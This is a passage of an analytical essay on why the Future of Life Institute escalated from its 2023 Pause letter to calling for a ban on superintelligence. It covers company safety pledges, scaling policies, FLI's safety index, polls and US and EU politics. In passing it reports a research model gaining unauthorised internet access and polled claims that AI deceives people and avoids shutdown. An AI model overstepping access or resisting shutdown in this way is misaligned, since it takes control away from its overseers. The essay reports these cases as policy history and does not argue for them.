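Six months after the letter, Google was preparing its next model, Gemini, and OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3. FLI marked the date by asking lawmakers for rules under which developers would register large concentrations of computing power, auditors would examine powerful systems, and governments would license deployment only when a developer had proved its system safe. Aguirre said leaders needed to be able to halt development when it became dangerous, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". In *The great AI "pause" that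 wasn't* (2023), he told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about Britain's coming summit on AI safety as a way to slow AI down.

FLI turned mainly to governments within half a year of the AI companies' refusal to pause. But the Pause letter had already called for governments to step in if the companies did not pause, as Fortune noted at the time, and FLI had been lobbying in Brussels since 2020. The refusal probably sped up a shift FLI had already begun.

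Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose help they would need. If he was right, FLI's public call for the labs to stop was partly a cause of its worsening relations with the industry, not only a result. Hoffman had an interest in the matter, since Inflection was training large models. Still, the letter accused the labs of an out-of-control race, which probably cooled relations at least somewhat.

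### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the US government. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) includes promises to bring in independent experts to help test systems before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. None of the companies promised to slow or stop training. Aguirre, who had asked for a pause, dismissed the commitments as "not nearly up to the task".

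Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the 16 companies that had signed by then had done. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and gave a point for each indicator the company itself had published evidence of meeting by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

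That last figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The more serious problem Wang and colleagues identified is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders still could not tell which ones the companies had kept. Their results support Aguirre's low opinion of the commitments, but they came too late to have caused it.

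In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 20 companies went much further. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. However, each company would choose its own thresholds, and no law enforced the pledge. The companies also promised that by a summit in Paris in February 2025 they would publish safety frameworks describing how they would do this. Eight of the 20 had failed to do so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

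FLI's 2024 position, which calls for a moratorium of at least 15 years, is dated 27 May, within a week of the Seoul pledges. FLI thus made its largest demand so far just as the companies made their strongest promise. This timing fits poorly with the view that FLI was reacting to steadily worsening behaviour. The companies had not yet had time to break the Seoul pledge, and the 2024 position does not mention it. FLI distrusted such promises in principle, for reasons it had given six months earlier.

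### Stopping after danger appears or before scaling up

The Seoul pledge extended the idea of a responsible scaling policy, which Anthropic had introduced in September 2023. A company with such a policy defines levels of danger and tests its models for the abilities that mark each level, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon. It sets out the safeguards each level requires and promises to pause if a model reaches a level before those safeguards are ready. If the tests find nothing alarming, the company is free to build larger models.

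In its 2024 position, the Future of Life Institute objected that such policies rely on a company to pause voluntarily, "under intense competitive pressure", and only once the danger is plain. The company can rewrite a voluntary policy, and it will be most tempted to do so when the policy requires a pause, because a model capable enough to trigger one is likely to be the most valuable the company has made. If testing finds the danger only after training, the dangerous model already exists, and someone could steal it.

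The complaint about timing is a little unfair, because a company can test during training and set its thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". These precautions depend on how good the tests are, and one expert who reviewed seven companies for FLI in 2025 had "very low confidence" that the companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time.

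FLI proposed instead to make companies meet safety requirements before they scale up. It published the scheme in its *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023), just before Britain's AI summit. FLI borrowed Anthropic's four safety levels and attached legal requirements to them. A system reaches one of the two upper levels if it has the listed abilities or if its training uses a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

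| Level | What puts a system there | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible potential for harm, like a program that only plays chess | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful | Developer registers with a national authority | National authorities audit the system |
| 3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or 10²⁶ FLOP | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical bound on the risk of major harm |
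| 4 | Potential to enable AGI, or 10²⁷ FLOP | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety |

The main difference is that under Anthropic's policy, the company's own staff would decide whether a model they had trained was too dangerous, while under FLI's scheme a developer would have to persuade government-appointed experts before training anything at level 3 or above. The drawback is that the experts would be judging a system that does not yet exist, so FLI used computation as a trigger, although it is only a rough guide to what a system will be able to do.

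Level 4 matters most for explaining FLI's later demands. The developer would have to prove mathematically that its system was controllable, secure against hackers and aligned with human values, among other things. Nobody knew how to prove any of this about a large language model. Tegmark and the researcher Steve Omohundro had recently proposed research towards such proofs, and The Decoder reported that they acknowledged the technical obstacles. So in November 2023 FLI was already proposing a rule that would have kept AGI off the market until researchers made a breakthrough that might take decades.

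The jump from six months to 15 years looks much less abrupt in light of the step between them. By the autumn of 2023, FLI had replaced its six-month pause with an open-ended safety requirement that implied a halt, and in May 2024 it set a minimum length for that halt. FLI did not describe the 2023 scheme as a ban. "So let's not pause AI", it wrote, before proposing to stop the training of ever-larger models until they met reasonable standards. But if no developer can meet a standard, it amounts to a ban until one can.

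FLI published its criticism of Anthropic's policy within about six weeks of the policy's release. Hardly any companies had promised to pause by then, so none had broken such a promise. FLI distrusted the companies because it expected competition to undermine these promises and because the companies had failed to heed one letter.

### FLI's grades for the companies

In the same document, FLI compared 17 approaches to governing AI on 12 criteria. Its own proposal met 11 of them, and Anthropic's met five. FLI had also chosen the criteria, so its high score was to be expected. A year later it began a more careful exercise, the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade the companies.

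FLI's staff choose the companies and the indicators, gather public documents, send the companies a survey, and pass everything to a panel. The panellists grade each company from A+ to F in up to six domains, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers, and may weight the indicators as they like. FLI averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), Tegmark invited the first panel, which included Bengio and Russell. The panel has since changed, but Russell, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal and Sneha Revanur of the campaign group Encode served in the first edition and were still grading in 2026.

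| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D− | D− |
| Mistral | | | | F |

The later grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). No company has ever done better than C+. The lowest grades are for "existential safety", meaning a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in that category in any edition is D+.

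Small changes in the index scores mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in July 2026 with a score of 2.28; a score of 2.3 would have kept it at C+. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back to 0.47 within a year, probably partly because the panel and the indicators changed. FLI cautioned in 2025 that the index rewards voluntary self-governance, which is less common in China, where the law already regulates AI developers. The index also relies mostly on what companies publish, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly.

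FLI's own role is a larger problem, because it campaigns for a ban on what most of these companies are trying to build, and low grades help its case. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panellists share FLI's concerns about advanced AI. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that Russell has said he wants proof that a company can keep the risk of losing control to one in a hundred million per year. A reviewer with that standard will almost automatically fail every company on existential safety. Each panellist's grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the committed campaigners on the panel grade more harshly than the others.

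In the 2026 edition, FLI gives companies credit for endorsing its Superintelligence Statement and for answering its survey. These are two of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on one indicator would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60). The two together could not change the order of the top four companies, although either would have been enough to give OpenAI its C+. Including them was still a mistake, because it gives critics an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

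Assessments by researchers outside FLI also found shortcomings in companies' safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic also scored highest there, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards do not fully explain the low scores. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit whose indicators and evidence FLI uses to grade safety frameworks, so the two assessments are not fully independent. Wang and colleagues, who had no such connection with FLI's index, ranked OpenAI first instead of Anthropic but also found large gaps between companies' promises and their published practices.

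Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected to the whole approach. It releases its models' weights so that customers can add their own safeguards, and it told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. FLI's panel has no good way to credit a company for spreading control more widely. But the graders in July 2026 also criticised Mistral's weak results on safety benchmarks, and its openness does not excuse those results.

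The index is therefore decent evidence that the companies' safeguards are uneven and poorly documented, and weaker evidence about how dangerous the companies are. It cannot have prompted the moratorium FLI proposed in May 2024, because FLI published the first grades that December. But it suggests that FLI had not given up on the companies, since FLI spent two years trying to make them compete for better grades. FLI began collecting evidence for the index in the same month it called for the moratorium, with the stated aim of encouraging responsible development. In 2026 Tegmark told Axios that the index was influencing discussions inside the companies and that their growing participation "shows that they care". OpenAI had refused to take part in the first round, but by 2026 it was among the five companies that answered the survey.

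### Superintelligence as a stated goal, and the industry in politics

During 2025 the companies became much more open about wanting to build superintelligence. Altman wrote in January that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Meta announced its own superintelligence effort that summer. This probably helped FLI settle on a narrow demand. A campaign against superintelligence is easier to explain when large companies say they are building it, and FLI could compare their stated goal with the results of its poll.

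However, FLI had already written in 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all aimed to build AGI and ultimately superintelligence. In 2025, many more people heard about this goal. The declarations therefore more plausibly explain the narrower scope and public style of the Superintelligence Statement than the decision to oppose superintelligence, which FLI had made by May 2024.

The industry was also putting money into politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). It had more than $100 million behind it and opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Meta also set up political committees. Companies had opposed particular bills before, including California's SB 1047, and the committees gave them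 a way to influence who was elected to write later ones.

The super PACs matter because the argument from competition relies on governments to act, and it fails if the companies can stop them. FLI therefore has good reason to seek votes as well as expert signatures. In the July 2025 index, Tegmark said that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and found it "pretty crazy" that companies so close to superintelligence, by their own account, still opposed regulation. But FLI was appealing to the public well before the super PACs existed. It ran advertisements about uncontrolled AI ahead of the British summit in 2023, and that September Aguirre cited a figure that 80% of Americans did not trust AI corporations to regulate themselves. Jaan Tallinn, an FLI founder who has also invested in AI companies, said then that people wanted regulation "even more than I realized".

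OpenAI made the relationship worse in the second half of 2025, when it sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including FLI and Encode. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company and suspected that he was behind some of its critics. Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015, so asking about FLI's funding was not absurd. Critics saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate small organisations. The subpoenas can explain little about the Statement, because FLI had already backed a moratorium for more than a year and must have been collecting its hundreds of first-day signatures at around the same time. They do complicate the index, because Revanur, who runs Encode, has since graded OpenAI.

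### Whether the refusal surprised FLI

In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." He said he was overwhelmed by the letter's success in starting a public debate. If Tegmark, who led the effort, expected the companies to refuse, their refusal taught him little and cannot have changed his mind about whether to trust them, so disappointment alone does not easily explain the institute's shift.

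Tegmark's recollection is probably accurate, though he may have understated how much he had hoped for a pause. He was speaking six months after the letter had failed to produce one, when it was convenient to have had a different goal all along. He sounded more hopeful on the day of the letter, when he called a coordinated pause the only chance to make the necessary changes. But he could have thought a pause was necessary without expecting it, and the fallback to governments suggests that FLI had planned for a refusal.

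Aguirre sounded more frustrated that autumn, and the refusal may have mattered more to him. Even so, it seems to have strengthened FLI's argument more than it changed FLI's beliefs. After March 2023, FLI could tell sceptics who suggested asking the companies first that it had already done so, with more than 30,000 signatures, and that the companies had gone on releasing models. This made the demand for law easier to defend to people who did not already agree with it.

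Tegmark also had an objection that applied however well the companies behaved. When TIME asked him in 2023 for the key ethical question about AI, he asked how it could be ethical for a few unelected technology leaders to take such risks on everyone's behalf. This objection leads fairly directly to the requirement for public consent in the 2024 position and the Statement, a requirement that the failure of voluntary promises does not explain. It also suggests that FLI would eventually have gone to governments even if the labs had paused for six months.

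Tegmark still favored licensing then. He wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires companies to show that a drug is safe before selling it. He was demanding legal regulation short of a ban, and the companies' conduct is enough to explain that demand.

### Retreats and pauses in 2026

Much of FLI's prediction about scaling policies came true in 2026. In February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and committed only to considering a pause, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. Reviewers for FLI found that year that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pause commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues had warned in December 2025 that companies measuring risk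 relative to competitors could all lower their standards together.

To its credit, FLI had described this mechanism in 2023. Most of the retreat came too late to explain FLI's demands, though OpenAI's change came early enough to have hardened attitudes before the Superintelligence Statement. The retreat barely affected Anthropic's marks in FLI's index. The company's overall score went from 2.67 to 2.66, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel evidently gave more weight to the detail in Anthropic's new policy than to the promise the company had dropped. This makes it harder to accuse the graders of just punishing whatever FLI dislikes, but it also means the index is a poor measure of whether a company would stop.

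In mid-2026 the companies came close to accepting FLI's account of their situation. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause, but only if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that everyone could verify. FLI complained that the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The complaint is fair, although FLI's own Statement does not specify how to establish that its conditions for lifting the ban have been met.

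Some voluntary limits have survived pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. If competition always overrode voluntary limits, Anthropic would have given in. But this limit applied to how a customer could use a finished model, and Anthropic could keep it without falling behind in building the next one.

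The companies' own pauses are harder for FLI to explain. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Neither company waited for a law or for its rivals to stop, and Anthropic announced its delay nine months after it had withdrawn its promise to pause alone.

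OpenAI paused after something had gone wrong, which fits part of FLI's objection well. Anthropic's pause is a counterexample, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Both pauses were short. The Pause letter had asked everyone to stop for six months, while OpenAI stopped for 11 days and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly without losing its lead, but FLI's argument was always about stops long enough for a company to lose it.

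On 28 September, during OpenAI's pause, FLI called for pressure on the companies to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Brakel wanted countries to press for an immediate limit until researchers had made the practice safe. He called a proposal by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for on-site inspectors an excellent first step, but wrote that private companies "cannot be trusted to police themselves" and warned governments not to shield them from liability in return. The Pause letter had made a similar request, but FLI now wanted governments to make it, and it gave no end date for the limit. Two months after FLI's call, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Anthropic called this an experiment, and it was a small step in the direction Brakel wanted.

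## Political openings and closings

FLI backed a 15-year moratorium in May 2024, after a year of unusual government interest in AI safety. It called for a prohibition in October 2025, after a year in which the US government had mostly dropped the subject. Politics may have contributed to both demands, but government interest would have had to encourage the first and the decline in US interest the second.

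### How politics can change a demand

An organisation that privately wants a ban may ask only for audits if it expects lawmakers to dismiss anything stronger. When lawmakers become worried themselves, demanding a ban does less damage to the organisation's credibility, so it can openly ask for one. If openings like this explain FLI's demands, the demands should have grown after its political successes, and mostly where it had succeeded.

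Defeat can also make an organisation bolder. While officials are listening, it has reason to keep its requests technical and its allies respectable. Once they stop, it has little to lose by annoying them, and the main way left to influence them is through voters, who will read a short demand but not detailed amendments. If losing access to officials explains FLI's demands, its turn to the public should have come after its defeats, and its efforts to persuade officials should have declined.

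### Amending the AI Act

FLI had its clearest success in Brussels. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it sorted AI systems by use, so that software for screening job applicants would face strict rules while a spam filter would face hardly any. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the proposal left the developers of such models largely exempt. FLI pressed to close this gap, along with other organisations including the Mozilla Foundation and the AI Now Institute, which worry more about present harms than about superintelligence.

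FLI opened a Brussels office in mid-2021. It had a staff of three, including Brakel, a former diplomat, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report. In March 2022, FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first among its ten subjects. Two months later, still before ChatGPT came out, FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made recommendations for four specific articles of the Act.

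In late 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, the member states' governments proposed that general-purpose systems should meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI. They left the hard questions for the Commission to settle later, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). NEWS.am credited FLI with influence over some of the most disputed parts of the law and reported that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a centre-right member of the European Parliament, called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic", if "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". ChatGPT probably did more than any position paper to show legislators why general-purpose models mattered, but FLI already had a text ready by the time they recognised this.

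The Pause letter asked AI labs to stop, but it did not change how FLI lobbied in Brussels, where FLI was helping to draft ordinary product regulation. Four months after the letter, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) still argued in terms that suited the final negotiations, saying that investment in computing power, data and talent, rather than regulation, would decide the future of European AI. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, Uuk described FLI as an organisation that "works closely with leading AI developers to prepare its policy positions".

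FLI won much of what it wanted in the AI Act, which the EU approved in 2024, but did not then ask for a ban on superintelligence in the same law. This fits poorly with the idea that success made FLI more demanding.

### Invitations in 2023

FLI also got a hearing in Washington and London. In October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited Tegmark to one of his closed forums, where senators heard from technologists, investors and campaigners. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order that made developers report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. FLI's scheme of that autumn would have required official approval of a safety plan at the same threshold. On 1 November Britain opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with FLI among the guests. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration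 that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

All these invitations came after the Pause letter, which probably helped to bring them about. FLI's leaders may well have learned from this that a blunt public demand gets an organisation into more meetings, when they might have expected fewer. That would have made the next such demand easier to publish.

By the spring of 2024 some American lawmakers were becoming less willing to regulate frontier AI. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, said in April that licensing frontier AI was "the wrong path". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate against frontier models. In mid-May the senators who had run the forums published a roadmap that put research spending first and proposed no licensing system. FLI's 2024 position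 is dated 27 May, soon after the roadmap.

When FLI published its call for a moratorium in 2024, it had succeeded with the AI Act and another summit had just ended in Seoul, but Washington was becoming less receptive. Neither the openings nor the closings explain why FLI called for a 15-year halt. A group that exploits an opening normally asks for somewhat more than lawmakers are offering, as FLI did article by article in Brussels, but no legislature was considering anything close to a halt of that length. If FLI had given up on officials, it would have taken its case to the public, but it published the 2024 position as a policy page without signatories or celebrities.

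### The poll behind the Statement

FLI released a national poll with the Superintelligence Statement so that it could claim to speak for most Americans. The US public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the sample to match the population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

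The interviewers described two kinds of AI system instead of asking about "superintelligence". "Expert-level AI" performs as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Respondents read that superhuman AI might make discoveries beyond any human researcher, outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of itself. They also read that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They then rated a series of benefits and risks as reasons for or against building it.

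The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 30% of respondents said developers should never build superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Nearly half of the combined 64% in FLI's headline therefore wanted something stricter than the Statement, which allows for an end to the ban. For expert-level AI, the figures were 17% and 40%, so a majority of 57% also opposed building AGI under current conditions, although FLI did not ask for that in the Statement.

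The 5% figure is less solid. It covers only people who wanted developers to build the technology "as quickly as possible", which FLI described as support for the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". Another 11% or so chose to leave the development of superhuman AI to normal business processes, which arguably better describes how companies were already working. Together, the two groups made up about 16% of respondents, still a small minority but about three times FLI's figure.

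The pollster called these 16% "bought in" and the 64% "not bought in". The Statement's second condition is "strong public buy-in", so FLI had measured something very close to that condition before setting it. FLI might use the same measure later to check whether the public has changed its mind. However, the categories concern development under current conditions, so someone who would accept superintelligence once it is safe counts as "not bought in". That person might change category as soon as scientists met the Statement's other condition.

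### How wording changes the answers

The descriptions in FLI's poll could have moved answers in both directions. Few people have a settled opinion about superhuman AI, so many respondents were probably forming one from what they had just read. Many would be alarmed by the claim that it might arrive within weeks of expert-level AI, and by a list of risks that included human extinction. The poll also described attractive benefits, and 67% of respondents considered solving all major scientific challenges a good reason to build it. This was a fairer presentation than advocacy groups often give, but it would still leave a respondent who had never thought about the subject more afraid.

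Respondents also tended to agree with whatever the pollster proposed. When they rated approaches one at a time, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Regulating AI "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, although software faces very little regulation. Many respondents must have endorsed incompatible policies.

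FLI reported that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards. Among people who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 72% were "not bought in" to superhuman AI, compared with 49% of low scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so the test to some extent sorted worried people into the knowledgeable group. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favourable to unrestricted development, and 46% supported it.

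In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters online. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows how much answers depend on the alternatives offered.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Several ways to proceed with superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once it is safe |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
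| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

Support for the ban fell by two-thirds when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. The institute concluded that voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were calling for prohibition. This counts against reading FLI's 64% as a mandate for a ban in particular. However, the ban in this question was much broader than the one in the Statement. It resembled the Pause letter in covering everything more powerful than current systems. The standards option was also described as preventing AI from evading human control, so voters who believed the description had little reason to want a ban as well. FLI argues that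 nobody can yet guarantee such control.

Public support for slowing AI also predated 2025. Soon after the Pause letter, between 58% and 61% of Americans told YouGov they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. Pollsters who asked a similar question, but left out how many technology leaders had signed and included the opposing view, estimated support at 51%. The questions differ too much to show whether support grew over the next two years, but because it was already widespread in 2023, it cannot explain why FLI waited until 2025 to base a campaign on it.

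### The American defeats

The defeats came later. In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train and made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. Because there was no federal law, the bill would in practice have set a national standard (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). OpenAI was among its opponents, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*).

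FLI reacted angrily to the veto but did not give up on legislation. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wrote that the bill would only have held companies to promises they had already made, and complained that they wanted to be "accountable to no one". He also called for laws "at the state, federal, and global levels", which suggests that FLI still thought it was worth working with officials.

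Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement for very large models. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts renamed it an "action" summit and gave safety a much smaller place on the agenda. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the US and Britain both refused to sign the closing declaration. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had worked on the EU's AI Act feared the Commission would yield to pressure from Trump and American companies and weaken the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which FLI had spent three years fighting for.

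Congress is harder to classify. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, a measure known as pre-emption. With no federal AI law, this would have left most of the industry unregulated. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt failed at the end of the year, and in December, according to Gizmodo, Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules he considered too burdensome. Energy Daily described pre-emption as the industry's top legislative priority and still a real possibility, with support from the White House.

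The fight threatened FLI's work in the states, but it also brought FLI new allies. Bannon and other right-wing populists opposed pre-emption alongside Democrats, state governors and children's safety groups. At the end of September the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code, training data and model weights to the energy secretary on request. Those who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. Dean Ball, who would soon criticise the Statement, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", Reason (2025) reported.

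Regulation became possible again in California as well. Weeks before the Statement, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) welcomed the law as a landmark in the same newsletter that announced the Statement, and advertised there for policy staff in Britain, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea. FLI had lost influence at the White House, but it was expanding its lobbying elsewhere and treated the public campaign as an addition to its work with governments.

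Aguirre later gave losing White House support as a reason for changing course. He told Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, that the US government had been the one entity, apart from "the overall mass of humanity", that could have put meaningful control on the companies, but that it was now backing them and wanted to keep them unrestrained. He said this in early 2026 about a different document, so it is only indirect evidence about the Statement. It fits the order of events, since the repeal and the Paris summit came eight or nine months before the Statement, and it explains why FLI would turn to the public rather than repeat its demands to officials.

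### A coalition without the industry

The Statement brought together people who agreed on little else. Besides Bannon and Rice, the signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, and seven former members of Congress from both parties. FLI's newsletter described a "political realignment" over AI.

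FLI then tried to turn the list into something more lasting. Tegmark invited about 90 people to a private meeting at a hotel in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), FLI's page for the meeting, dates it to 26 to 28 January 2026, though Nguyen, writing for The Verge, put it in early January. The page lists participants from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union, Bannon's programme War Room and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. Parents' groups and AI safety organisations also came. Joe Allen, a former War Room correspondent, told Nguyen that Tegmark had also invited him to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan.

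Nobody from the AI industry was invited. Emilia Javorsky, who directs FLI's programme on positive futures, called this "a very deliberate design choice", made because she had seen corporate interests use their size and money to dominate other events. The exclusion was a large change for FLI, which had once prepared its positions with leading developers.

The outcome depended heavily on who was invited. In New Orleans, every position in the final text won at least 94% approval, above the 90% required at Asilomar. The text included the Superintelligence Statement's prohibition almost word for word, which the company researchers at Asilomar would probably have blocked. Because FLI chose the guests at both meetings, this does not show that the country's views had shifted by a similar amount.

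Hardin's (2026) *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* announced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which FLI published on 4 March 2026 with 33 principles under five headings. (Dawn counted 34, possibly because the draft on the meeting's page lists one principle twice.) The signatories want an off switch for powerful systems, a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. They also want companies to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, much as drug companies test medicines.

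Only one of the 33 principles concerns superintelligence, which was probably sensible politics. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among potential worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. People may tell a pollster that they oppose superintelligence but not care enough to call a senator. By campaigning on children and jobs as well, FLI could recruit organisations that would never have formed around human extinction.

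FLI's work with Florida followed the same approach. On 9 March FLI announced that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from AI companion apps. Together they would write a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for residents to report harm. The partnership gave FLI a working relationship with a prominent Republican governor while the Republican White House was trying to limit state AI laws, though none of this work restrains the development of superintelligence.

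Some of the coalition's support is weaker than it looks. FLI at first told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, when only its Tech Institute had. The Tech Institute then published its own statement on the page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), supporting the "spirit" of the principles and insisting that work be central to any debate about AI. It also asked people to recognise the technology's limits, which is a very different concern from Aguirre's. Allies with such different concerns can oppose the companies together and still disagree about the details of a law.

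Some industry figures have since renewed their support. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later head of Microsoft's AI division, is now one of more than 900 individual signatories of the Declaration. He signed the research letter in 2015 but was not among the signatories FLI promoted for the Superintelligence Statement. His signature suggests that FLI kept companies out of the drafting but did not refuse their support afterwards.

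### The order of events

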